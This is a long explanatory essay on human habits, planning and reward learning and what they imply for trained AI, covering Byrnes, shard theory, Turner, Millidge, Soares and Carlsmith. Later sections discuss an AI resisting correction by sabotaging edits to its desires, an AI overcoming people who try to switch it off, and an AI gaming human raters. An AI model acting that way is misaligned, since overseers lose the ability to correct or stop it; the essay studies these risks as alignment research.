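Friston and colleagues proposed another theory in which habits do not depend on values. In their simulation, an agent in a T-shaped maze does not know which arm holds the reward, but can find out by visiting a cue at the bottom. At first it checks the cue, but after about 20 trials in a stable maze it is confident enough to go straight to the reward. By then it can also act from habit, because it has learned, by observing its own purposeful behaviour, which moves it usually makes.

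Others think habit and model-free learning belong together. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* points out that, in both classic habit theory and model-free learning, people respond based on past rewards instead of their current goals. The repetition theory allows for this too, since past rewards help determine which action a person repeats. To find out whether reward has an effect apart from repetition, an experimenter has to vary the two separately.

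In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) used two new tasks to vary how often people made a response without changing its value, or independently of its value. People had stronger habits for the responses they had made more often, and the strength of these habits had little relation to measures of habit that depend on value. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) also reports a bias towards repeating actions that does not depend directly on past rewards. As people repeated their actions, this bias reduced the influence of goal-directed control.

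### A teaching signal for repetition

If brains learn by repetition, they need a signal to drive that learning. In the repetition rule, the term c − H(s, a) is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly it was already inclined to do it. The error is large when an animal makes an unusual movement and close to zero when it does what it always does.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in mice that had to move one way or the other depending on a sound. They found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, behaved like an action prediction error. By manipulating the signal, they showed that it strengthens the connection between a sound and the movement that regularly follows it, regardless of value.

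Their simulations and experiments also showed that action prediction errors alone cannot produce reward-guided learning. A mouse first needs reward prediction errors to learn which movement earns a reward, and action prediction errors then help make that response stable. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig had proposed the same division of labour, except that here the process that finds the right action may itself be model-free.

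The result is strong evidence that a mammal's brain can learn from repetition itself, but it does not show that all habits form this way. The tail of the striatum is a different area from the dorsolateral striatum, where damage keeps overtrained rats goal-directed. Learning to respond to a sound also differs from continuing to work for unwanted food.

### Working memory in place of stored values

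The experiments on repetition don't settle whether people also learn stored values as the model-free rule describes. In many simple tasks, people gradually come to choose the rewarded option, and model-free learning predicts their choices well. But another combination of processes might produce the same gradual improvement.

Anne Collins tested this possibility in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (2025), using seven datasets with 594 people in all. The participants had to learn which of several keys was correct for each picture, from feedback after every press. Some blocks had only a few pictures, and others had more. People can hold only a few recent answers in working memory, so comparing the blocks helps to separate working memory from slower learning.

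Researchers had usually assumed that the slower learning was model-free. Collins found that a habit-like process explained it better. This process strengthened the link between a picture and the key the person pressed, even when the key was wrong, so people with many pictures to learn repeated earlier mistakes more often than a model-free learner would.

In this account, working memory stores the outcomes, but it holds little and fades quickly. The habit-like process lasts longer but does not distinguish right key presses from wrong ones. Neither process follows the model-free rule on its own, but together they look like learning from reward, because working memory leads the person to press the right key often enough for that to become a habit.

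The tasks that Collins analysed have clear right answers, which suits working memory. People may rely more on stored values when rewards are uncertain and they have to average over many outcomes. But even then, simple stored values don't seem to fully explain their choices. Eckstein and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural-cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, built neural networks into standard learning models to find out what the standard models miss, and found that people's choices draw on more memory of past events than a single running value for each option can hold.

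### Comparing human habits with trained networks

None of these theories is needed to distinguish behaviour that is sensitive to outcomes from behaviour that is not. An experimenter can apply outcome devaluation to anything that acts, including an artificial neural network, but the human experiments show that the result can easily mislead. The experimenter has to check that the outcome has lost its value for the system and that the system has registered the change. The result may also depend on how much time the system has to respond.

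Doubts about what drives human habits make it much harder to infer from them how reward affects a network. Reinforcement learning commonly makes a network more likely to repeat an action that earns more reward than expected, and less likely to repeat one that earns less. This is model-free learning in the broad sense, even if the network stores no explicit values. If human habits were also model-free, they would be a natural example of what such training produces. But if they come from repetition, performing an action without reward would strengthen a person's habit and weaken a network's tendency to repeat it.

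The repetition rule is more like imitation, in which a network learns to reproduce actions that someone else chose. Training a language model to predict human text is an example, because each update makes the next word in the text more likely, whether or not that word benefited its writer. In the brain, by contrast, the copying process reproduces choices made by another process in the same person.

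These doubts weaken one argument for expecting trained networks to remain bundles of heuristics. People do a great deal out of habit, but if many of their habits repeat choices they first made on purpose, we can infer little from how common habits are about what reward would produce in a system that starts with no purposes. Low planning weights from the two-step task also support the argument only weakly, since some of the people with low weights were probably planning with the wrong model of the task. None of this shows that reward would produce a planner, because people's ability to plan may not come from reward either.

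## Brains as a model of planning machines, 2012 to 2022

People concerned about AI risk were drawing on this neuroscience well before the recent doubts about human habits. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, used it to ask what people really value. His essay *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* discussed Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Working that out would be easier if each person had a utility function, a consistent score for every possible outcome, but human choices are too inconsistent to fit one.

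Muehlhauser suggested that the inconsistency might come from three systems that value options separately and all influence the final choice: model-based planning, model-free learning and Pavlovian control. Under Pavlovian control, an animal learns what a cue predicts, but evolution has fixed how it responds. It approaches cues that predict something good and withdraws from cues that predict something bad. Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe these responses as powerful but inflexible alternatives to learning which actions work.

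Pavlovian responses such as walking towards food usually help, because food seldom moves away. In 1986 Hershberger made food move away when animals approached it and come closer when they retreated, and the animals could not help approaching. Unlike a habit, which depends on what an animal has done or gained in a situation before, a Pavlovian response depends only on what the cue predicts, and can persist even when the animal loses its reward as a result. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, note that such responses may also interfere with thinking. They may be why people in the maze task of Huys and colleagues stopped exploring a sequence of moves as soon as it included a large loss.

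### A utility function behind the habits

Muehlhauser took the three systems from a 2011 book chapter by Peter Dayan. According to the chapter, the systems could recommend different actions even if they all served the same utility function, and the planner's choices would fit that function best. Muehlhauser added that people might, on reflection, disown their habits and Pavlovian reactions as shortcuts used in place of planning. If so, an AI could ignore those two systems and infer a person's values from the planner alone.

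He made only modest claims for this idea. Nobody knew how the three systems combine to produce a choice, or whether the planner uses anything like a coherent utility function. He also quoted Yudkowsky's worry about later discovering that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" In the comments, he called the result extremely weak and preliminary. After criticism, he changed his statement that he "would" embrace the planner's extrapolated preferences to say that he "might".

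One reader objected that natural selection had acted only on the combined output of the three systems, so there was no reason to trust any one of them alone. Suppose an outcome deserves a value of 20, and habits and Pavlovian reactions have always supplied 15. A planner that supplied the other 5 would have been good enough for our ancestors, but an AI that used only the planner would badly undervalue the outcome. Another reader suspected that the three systems were really one, behaving inconsistently in different situations. Others pointed out that repeating what worked before is often sensible once the time and effort of thinking are counted, and that people may get much of their enjoyment from things they do not plan.

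A commenter raised a more serious objection in one line, asking where the planner's final goals come from. A planner needs information about how good each outcome is before it can choose an action. If that information comes from elsewhere in the brain, isolating the planner would leave out much of what Muehlhauser was looking for.

### Thoughts, judgements and drives

In a series of essays between 2020 and 2022, Byrnes proposed that the brain is a model-based reinforcement learner whose goals originate in hardwired drives but get most of their content from learning.

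The cortex learns a model of the world from scratch, mainly by predicting what the senses will pick up next. It uses this model to produce thoughts, including memories, expectations and plans. Other areas, chiefly in the striatum and amygdala, learn to assess each thought. They guess its valence, Byrnes's term for the brain's overall judgement of whether a thought is good or bad, and make hundreds of more specific predictions, such as that the animal is about to taste salt. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain the drives, combine these assessments with information about the body, such as hunger or pain, to determine the thought's actual valence.

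A thought with positive valence persists and can trigger movement, while one with negative valence gives way to another thought. Someone deciding between the gym and a café therefore imagines one and then the other, and Byrnes thinks simpler animals do the same. Hippocampal recordings show that rats at a fork in a maze represent the two paths one after the other, which may be what they are doing when they stop and look back and forth.

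Byrnes presents this as his own view, not a consensus among neuroscientists, and he relies partly on introspection. If he is right, Yudkowsky's worry was justified, because the drives that make the planner work towards things like love and friendship lie outside the planner.

### From a slice of cake to a plan

Byrnes illustrates the account with prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. As he lifts his first forkful, his brain predicts only mild pleasure. The taste then reaches the cortex and the brainstem, and hardwired circuits in the brainstem respond strongly. His brain uses the mismatch to correct its assessments, so the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" in his world model now has a high valence. An innate liking for certain tastes has produced a desire that evolution could not have specified, for a particular cake.

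Two years later he thinks of the cake. The thought is slightly pleasant because it activates the same concept. Thinking of a way to get some cake is more pleasant, deciding to do it is more pleasant still, and lifting the fork is the most pleasant. Thoughts with higher valence tend to displace those with lower valence, so he moves from idle musing to planning to action. He can even order the cake while nauseated. Nausea makes the idea unattractive, but the learned valence may outweigh that effect, or he may find the thought of himself as someone with foresight attractive enough to act on.

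Eli Tyre, a reader, found a weakness in this explanation. In Byrnes's first published version, a thought was more attractive the more strongly it activated the concept of eating the cake. But a vivid daydream about the cake surely activates that concept more than looking up a cash machine on a map to get money for eggs and milk, even though only the map search is likely to lead to a cake. Byrnes replied that some signal in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the brain learns early in life that this signal predicts good outcomes. He rewrote the step in January 2026 and takes no position on what the signal is.

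That reply is reasonable, but it leaves an important gap in the account. Byrnes explains why a person would favour a good plan once it comes to mind. He says much less about how the cortex comes up with a workable plan among all the thoughts it could produce, and he admits he has no rigorous model of this stage.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Byrnes found his most striking evidence for hardwired drives in an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They put 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A tube then squirted water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes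 pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. After the rats recovered from the deficiency, their attraction to the salt lever partly reversed, although they had not tasted the concentrated salt again.

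A purely model-free rat would have avoided the lever, because its stored value for the lever was strongly negative. A rat that planned using remembered outcomes would have avoided it too, because it could have predicted that salt was coming but remembered such intense saltiness only as disgusting. In Adams and Dickinson's devaluation experiments, by contrast, the rats had learned to refuse the food before the test.

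Robinson and Berridge explain the change using a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving aside events further in the future, the lever's power to attract or repel is

motivational value = learned value + log κ,

where κ depends on the state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stands. Suppose that value is −2. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the motivational value becomes +1 without any new learning.

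This describes the reversal but does not explain how the brain produces it. If κ rose for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that the rats must have learned what each lever predicted as well as how good or bad that outcome was, and that the brain then revalued the predicted taste according to the body's current needs. They call this model-based, but acknowledge that nobody has worked out a full algorithm for it. The process need not involve much foresight. In one version, which goes back to Pavlov, the cue activates some of the brain areas that respond to the taste, and so takes on whatever appeal the taste would now have.

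Other experiments suggest that rats learn which cues go with salt before they need salt. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) report that rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. Later, with both compartments dry, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the plain water compartment. When the researchers swapped the two groups' states, the preferences swapped too. This resembles the latent learning of Tolman and Honzik's rats, except that a bodily need, rather than food in the goal box, revealed what the rats had learned.

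### What the salt rats were doing

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes inferred that a hardwired circuit rewards the cortex for expecting salt when the body is short of it. He also described the rats as carrying out a foresighted plan. He later withdrew that description because the rats were nibbling a lever, and touching it had never affected whether they got a squirt of salt. Byrnes now thinks that expecting something good gave the rats a burst of motivation, which they directed at whatever had their attention.

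He replaced the essay with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), which compares the salt rats with others that failed to adjust. Dickinson and Balleine had trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. They apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

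Byrnes suggests that specific bodily predictions, such as "salt is coming", fade when the outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away, whereas learned valence extends to much more distant outcomes. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press and then walk to the drink. In a related study, rats trained while hungry were later tested when full. They kept pressing a lever that was two steps from the food but seldom opened the flap that was one step from it.

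An older experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas is even harder to reconcile with planning. Some rats had pressed a lever for salt water, while plain water arrived from time to time whatever they did. Other rats had pressed for plain water, and the salt water arrived by itself. When the researchers deprived both groups of salt and disconnected the lever, the two groups pressed it equally often. Rats that were planning should have pressed more if the lever had given them salt water. The need for salt seems to have energised the rats without directing them to the action that had produced it.

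The 2013 result has other possible explanations. Byrnes concedes that the rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point, eaten slightly salty food, and then generalised from that experience. The models in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) let the body's state alter the value of salt directly. The second model is an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning agent with an added measure of how far the body is from its ideal state. Dayan and Berridge also cite a study in which rats without a neocortex still revalued salt, which would be a problem for an account in which the cortex supplies the expectation. Byrnes answers that the study did not test whether those rats would seek salt from memory alone.

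The experiment is good evidence that a bodily need can immediately change the value of a learned prediction, but it is poor evidence that rats plan. It also bears on Muehlhauser's proposal, because if an innate drive determines whether salt is worth having, studying only the part of the brain that works out how to get salt would not reveal why the animal wants it.

### Wanting something other than reward

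The cake example also shows why Byrnes does not expect such an agent to pursue reward itself. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he describes a planner with desires and a demon that edits them. When an experience brings more or less reward than the planner's desires predicted, the demon adjusts the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about. The demon doesn't understand the world or the desires. Together, the planner and the demon tend towards more reward, but the planner is trying to get cake, keep friends or avoid stubbing a toe.

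Such a planner could still come to want the reward signal, but Byrnes points out that when an existing desire already predicts a reward, there is no prediction error to correct. For example, a child learns that sweets are good, and later learns that certain signals in the brain accompany eating them. Because the thought of sweets already predicts the reward, this knowledge does not make the child crave the signals. Byrnes thinks most people have a weak desire to feel good for its own sake and care about other things too. In shard theory, which appeared the following year, reward also shapes desires without necessarily becoming what the agent wants.

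Byrnes therefore sees the human brain as a warning to AI developers. Its design evidently produces agents that understand the world and get things done, and researchers are trying to build machines along similar lines. But a developer who chose the reward would not be choosing the agent's desires. Those would depend on what the agent happened to be thinking about when rewards arrived, and they would be tangled and hard to inspect. They could also conflict, as when a person wants both to get up early and to stay in bed.

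An agent that understood its own design might also resist correction. Byrnes would not mind if his taste in ice cream drifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects that a capable planner would, by default, protect its current desires by sabotaging whatever edits them. Developers might avoid this by getting the agent to want the editing to continue, though he thinks they would probably need tools for reading its world model. He does think it is worth copying the way salt deficiency immediately changed what the rats wanted, because a similar arrangement might let a human supervisor change an AI's motives at the press of a button.

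The warning applies to machines whose designers build planning in. Byrnes says that planning may or may not arise in model-free systems, depending on the details of the network. He also says that evolution produced the brain's learning algorithms and overall architecture. On his account, humans show what a planner with learned desires can be like, but they are weaker evidence about whether training will produce a planner when nobody has built planning in.

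### What counts as model-based

Byrnes doubts that model-free and model-based control are fundamentally different. He regards model-free learning as model-based learning with an extremely simple model. If your whole field of vision turned blue every few hours and then yellow, you would soon expect yellow after blue without knowing why. Expecting a chess master to beat a beginner takes far more knowledge, but Byrnes thinks people acquire it by learning patterns in the same way. The brain needs some model of the world to recognise X even when it learns something that may look model-free, such as "it feels good when I do X".

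Byrnes therefore objects to how Dayan and Berridge use "model-based". They apply the term both to planning with a learned model of the world and to the revaluation of salt, which he attributes to a hardwired rule. They also call habits model-free, whereas he thinks the urge to bite one's nails and the idea of going out to buy sweets are both thoughts that the cortex produces from its world model.

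Like Dolan and Dayan, Miller and colleagues think that decisions can be model-based to different degrees, but they put habits in a separate category. Even if the difference is one of degree, it can matter a great deal. For example, a rat with just enough of a model to recognise the lever would still fail a devaluation test.

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, used "model-based" more narrowly than Byrnes, to mean planning by using the model to explicitly simulate a sequence of actions and their results. Byrnes answered that they disagreed only about terminology. He accepted that nearly all AI papers describing their methods as model-based use this kind of simulation, but attributed this to groupthink about how to build such systems. He also agreed with Millidge that step-by-step simulation is not part of the brain's built-in algorithm, and suggested that people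 sometimes learn it as a strategy for thinking.

The two men could easily settle the terminology, but what they agreed on affects how far the human case supports predictions about AI. By Byrnes's definition, every voluntary human action is model-based, including biting one's nails, so calling people model-based does not show that they search for the best way to reach their goals. And if people have to learn to simulate the future step by step, then a learning system acquired the most deliberate kind of human planning, though it may have needed a good deal of innate machinery to do so.

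## Humans as evidence that learned systems stay heuristic, and the replies, 2022 to 2024

Byrnes used the brain to warn about planners whose desires nobody had chosen. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started from similar neuroscience but emphasised how reward builds up particular ways of thinking and acting, one situation at a time. Their shard theory is the source of much of the argument that human minds are collections of heuristics and that trained AI systems will be too.

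A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Similar thoughts then come more readily in similar situations, and together they form something like a friendship shard.

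David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, traces the process from birth. On this account, a newborn's cortex produces more or less random actions. Eventually the baby gets a lollipop onto its tongue, and the sugar sets off a genetically specified reward circuit. The circuit cannot recognise a lollipop, but it might simply strengthen whatever the cortex had begun doing in the last 30 seconds. If the baby was reaching for a bright red disc, it becomes more likely to reach for such discs again. If crying brings a lollipop into view, the baby learns to cry too, and the two responses form a chain.

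Real lollipops turn up in many different situations, so this crude rule strengthens many cues and actions that tend to lead to sugar. Udell therefore expects a simple learner to end up with a broad mix of values instead of a single goal. The rule also strengthens random movements that happened to come before a reward, but these seldom lead to further rewards, so at most they survive as tics.

Pope applies this to AI because he thinks brains and neural networks learn in much the same way. He told AXRP that people, like language models, get most of their abilities by learning to predict what they will perceive next, and that a smaller amount of reinforcement learning directs those abilities. He accepts that genes give the cortex a structure at birth, but thinks this structure contains little information about behaviour. The comparison would be weaker if people had innate machinery for valuing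 or planning.

Pope also hopes to use the resemblance, because he thinks an AI that formed its values through a humanlike process might acquire parts of human values that nobody had thought to specify. He compares this to copying a painting without knowing which of its features matter. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a second painter will also reproduce the brushwork and the smell of the paint.

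### Shards that plan

Shard theory allows for planning. Udell describes the smallest shards as fixed responses to a cue, but he thinks large ones can use a model of the world to look ahead. He gives the example of someone who turns down a place at a prestigious law school because they expect life there to make them more selfish, even though the money would serve most of their aims. Similarly, most people know heroin would be intensely rewarding but avoid it because they foresee what it would do to everything else they care about.

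Udell models such choices as negotiations between shards. When negotiation goes badly, a person may alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. If it went perfectly, the person would behave much like someone maximising a single utility function, with each shard as one term. Udell therefore sees shards as the form a utility function takes in a trained agent with limited brainpower, not as an alternative to utility functions.

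Pope's account of values also includes planning. On AXRP he distinguished the plans that come to a person's mind from how the person ranks them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people first think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body out. Their values have already shaped which options they consider. They then plan in the ordinary sense, by comparing those options and choosing one.

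So people can consist of shards and still plan. Shard theory supports the idea that learned minds remain heuristic policies only if the shards that plan are weak or seldom in control, and Udell's overview gives no measurements of either. It also leaves unexplained how people get better with age at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards, although their reward circuits have presumably become no more sophisticated. Udell thought that such puzzles might falsify the theory, and that it would probably fail anyway, as most ambitious theories do.

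### What reward does to a policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training on reward does not generally produce reward optimisers, although many people expected capable systems trained this way to end up pursuing reward itself. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward.

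Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training. But the training has not strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize it.

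The mathematics of training supports part of this. In REINFORCE, a simple method for training a policy, each update has the form

φ ← φ + α(R − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

Here φ stands for the strengths of the network's connections, α is the learning rate, and R − b is how far the reward exceeded a baseline, such as the usual reward. The last term is the direction in which to change φ to raise the probability of action a in situation s. The reward scales the change and determines whether it makes the action more or less likely. The network does not have to represent or predict the reward.

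The robot may still have goals. Turner imagines a more capable robot that plans ahead to get rubbish into bins, and leaves the button alone because pressing it would make the robot stop caring about rubbish. His argument is about what a trained system aims at, and leaves open whether the system plans or follows a heuristic policy.

Turner used people as evidence, since they learn to care about things like dogs and mostly would not give them up for direct stimulation of their reward circuits. But he acknowledged that some people care a great deal about pleasure for its own sake. He thought that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the enjoyment of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza they would not enjoy.

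In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called humans fairly weak evidence, because much besides reward learning shapes them. He doubted, for example, that reward could explain the details of people's fear of death or their desire for their children to succeed. He also argued that training should favour a system that does whatever it expects to bring reward, because it will tend to score higher than one that tries to complete the task. As a practical case, Lukas Finnveden argued that if human raters supply the reward, an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like.

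Turner replied that a capable system might avoid experiences that would change it. Suppose it has been trained to seek raspberries, which bring a reward of 1, and a blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. If the system foresees that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it may never enter the maze. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, objected that a system able to predict how training would change it could also predict the larger reward, and would normally go and get it. In both arguments the system looks ahead, which a policy made only of reflexes could not do.

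### Why the restricted claim does not cover people

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and a widely used successor, PPO. He still expected similar conclusions for many model-based systems, but thought it would matter how much of a system's computation went into searching at the moment of choice. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked that training on text may give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that reinforcement learning may then strengthen them.

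Restricting the claim to model-free learners makes people an awkward example. Seth Herd, who worked for more than twenty years on computer models of the brain, pointed out in 2024 that people are model-based at least some of the time, particularly when they make important decisions. The claim therefore does not cover them, and Herd thinks it does not cover the AI systems most worth worrying about either.

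People don't seem to maximise reward. They sacrifice their lives for others, and usually say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfectly enjoyable life. Herd argues that people do pursue reward, but badly. Someone considering the machine may picture the family left behind, and that vivid thought can outweigh many vaguer pleasures. He expects more capable planners to pursue reward more accurately. Another reader objected that some very rational people give up reward for the things they hold dearest, so any trend towards more accurate reward-seeking must be weak. Herd's explanation is also hard to test, because almost any sacrifice could be called a miscalculation.

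In the comments on Turner's essay, Byrnes had suggested the weaker claim that a model-based learner will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. People are good evidence for this, since a single clear case is enough, but they are much weaker evidence about what a typical trained network will aim at.

Model-free training can also produce a system that responds to rewards more flexibly than the training method does. The writer Gwern Branwen illustrated this with a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to choose the left lever and, if the reward moves to the right one, keeps choosing the left until further training changes its connections. A network with a memory of recent rewards, trained by the same method, might choose the wrong lever five times and then switch with no further training. Branwen concluded that model-free training had produced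 a learner that optimises reward. But he also noted that a one-line rule for counting failures could produce the same behaviour. Passing a devaluation test would be better evidence of planning.

### Three kinds of steering

In 2023 Herd distinguished three ways in which people steer towards outcomes. The first is a response trained by past rewards. For example, Herd might open the fridge as he passes it, even when he isn't hungry. With enough experience he may stop doing this when he is full, because it brings no reward then. A trained response can therefore come to depend on a person's current needs, and look goal-directed, without any search.

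The second is model-based choice, as when someone looks a few moves ahead in a game. In the third, a person adopts a goal, such as starting a business, and works backwards to steps that might achieve it. Each step can become a smaller goal with its own plan.

The two-step task and the spaceship games mainly measure the second kind of steering, so a low planning weight in them is weak evidence of how well someone can run a project. Herd thought AI systems had so far managed the second and third kinds only in a very limited form, but that adding the third would be tempting because it helps so much with complicated tasks. Programs that prompted a language model to write a plan and then work on each step separately already did a simple version of the third kind.

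### Direct and amortised optimisation

In December 2022, Millidge proposed a more exact way to describe the difference, as one between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser searches possible actions at the moment of choice for the one that scores best on some objective. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from situations to good answers in advance, so it needs little or no search later. Training takes a lot of computation, but the system reuses what it learned every time it acts.

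Millidge wrote both as problems in statistics. Let x be the data in front of the system and θ the answer it has to find. Direct optimisation solves a new problem for each x:

θ* = argmin over θ of KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)].

"Argmin" means the value that makes the following quantity as small as possible. KL measures how far a candidate probability distribution, q, is from the one that the system's model implies, p. Amortised optimisation solves one problem in advance for a whole dataset of situations and good answers:

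φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(θ*, f(x; φ)).

Here f is a function, usually a neural network, with adjustable parameters φ, and L measures how far its answer is from the good answer θ*. Readers found slips in Millidge's original notation, including a θ where the second formula needs φ. One reader suggested a simpler version of direct optimisation, in which an agent picks the available action with the lowest loss.

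Suppose the task is to find the number whose square root is x. Given 10, a direct optimiser tries candidates, checks their square roots and settles on 100. An amortised optimiser might have been trained on only two examples, 1 with the answer 1 and 2 with the answer 4, and fitted the straight line 3x − 2. It answers at once and does well near its examples, giving 2.5 for 1.5 when the right answer is 2.25. But for 10 it gives 28, far from the right answer of 100.

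In reinforcement learning, model-free methods are amortised and planning is direct. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, searches through possible moves, and it narrows the search with a learned policy that suggests moves and a learned value function that judges positions. Millidge thought that shard theory describes amortised optimisers, whereas Yudkowsky's arguments are about a direct optimiser of unlimited power.

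He concluded from research on habit and planning that people use both. He expected near-future AI to be a hybrid too, and mainly amortised, because searching through an open-ended world takes so much computation. He said he was highly uncertain about this.

Millidge also thought that mainly amortised systems would probably be safer. With more computing power, a direct optimiser can search further and find actions unlike any it has taken before, whereas an amortised optimiser only matches the pattern in its training data more closely. If dangerous actions are rare in that data, extra computing power should therefore make an amortised optimiser less likely to take them. It also needs many examples to learn something new, so its abilities are less likely to jump suddenly.

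This argument depends heavily on where the data come from. One reader pointed out that a system trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data. With enough exploration, the dangerous solutions that a search would find could also appear in the data, and removing them might be as hard as restricting the search. Another reader doubted that anyone could predict a system's errors in unfamiliar situations from its performance in familiar ones.

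An amortised optimiser might also learn to search. Millidge thought this would be difficult within a single pass through a network, because each pass has a fixed number of steps, but more feasible over several passes, when a language model writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. He compared this to human planning. Developers have since trained language models to reason in this way at length, so his argument about single passes now applies to less of what these models do.

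The human case is not very reassuring about safety either. If Millidge is right that people are mainly amortised, then a small amount of search, combined with good learned intuitions and shared among many people, was enough to invent nuclear weapons, which were far beyond anything in their ancestors' experience.

### People without a utility function

In April 2023 Millidge argued that people do not maximise a utility function. Apart from basic needs such as food and water, he wrote, they don't seem to optimise very strongly for anything. They also behave in ways that a system maximising a fixed utility function should not. They often do not know what they want from life, their values conflict and vary with the situation, and they act against the values they profess. A conversation or a book can change those values dramatically.

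Millidge's explanation is that no part of the brain stores a fixed utility function or directly maximises one. Rewards train people to meet their basic needs. Once people have met those needs, they rely more on ideas about what one should do, which they absorb mainly through language and from the people around them. They can plan towards these ideas, but Millidge thinks such planning is slow and that people have to learn it.

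One reader replied that this might be true of average people, but not of smarter and more reflective ones. The reader said that start-up founders, professional athletes and AI researchers all seemed to be optimising hard, and that Millidge himself was putting great effort into steering humanity's future. Millidge accepted that people optimise for outcomes, but said his claim was about how their brains do it. He thought even the most driven person was probably closer to an average human than to a true utility maximiser.

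The reader then asked why the method mattered. It makes little difference whether a trader beats the market by searching or by learned intuition. Either method, at human level or even somewhat below it, could be deadly if used for the wrong goal. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from human inconsistency that similar AI systems would be harmless. But inconsistency still affects how far a system would go, because an agent with several conflicting aims has less reason to sacrifice everything to one of them.

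Millidge suspected that the balance might shift toward explicit reasoning as AI improves. More intelligent people seem to rely on it more, and many people say they want to act less from habit and instinct. AI systems might develop the same tendency, especially if planning improved their performance. Another reader doubted the evidence, guessing that many people, including some of the smartest, would enjoy being more spontaneous.

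### Obstacles in long projects

Soares emphasizes what a system can get done. In 2023 he observed that AI systems were not very good at long projects, such as large and novel engineering work, and did not seem to want much. He considered these more or less the same fact and noted that both were already changing.

He reasons that long projects run into obstacles that nobody can list in advance. A system that went off in a new direction at each obstacle would seldom finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Humans also keep returning to the same target, as when they hunt a prey animal to extinction and then find something else to eat.

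Soares defines wanting by behaviour, so this applies to shards and amortised optimisers as much as to planners. He had also questioned whether simple rewards could produce a system capable of such projects. In 2022 he argued that Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds.

Soares expects an AI that can overcome obstacles in general to also overcome people who try to switch it off. Success at long projects does not by itself imply this. A builder who copes with storms and late deliveries will usually stop when the client cancels the job. Soares expects AI to be different because he thinks training will leave it with targets that neither its developers nor its users chose, so cancelling the job would not remove its reason to continue. The danger therefore depends on his separate claim about where the targets come from,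 as well as on the AI's persistence.

### Messy pursuit of goals

Carlsmith takes a middle position in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his 2023 report on scheming. In a cleanly goal-directed system, the goal is separate from the abilities that serve it, so a developer could in principle replace the goal without changing anything else. In a messy one, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and goals are hard to distinguish from beliefs and skills.

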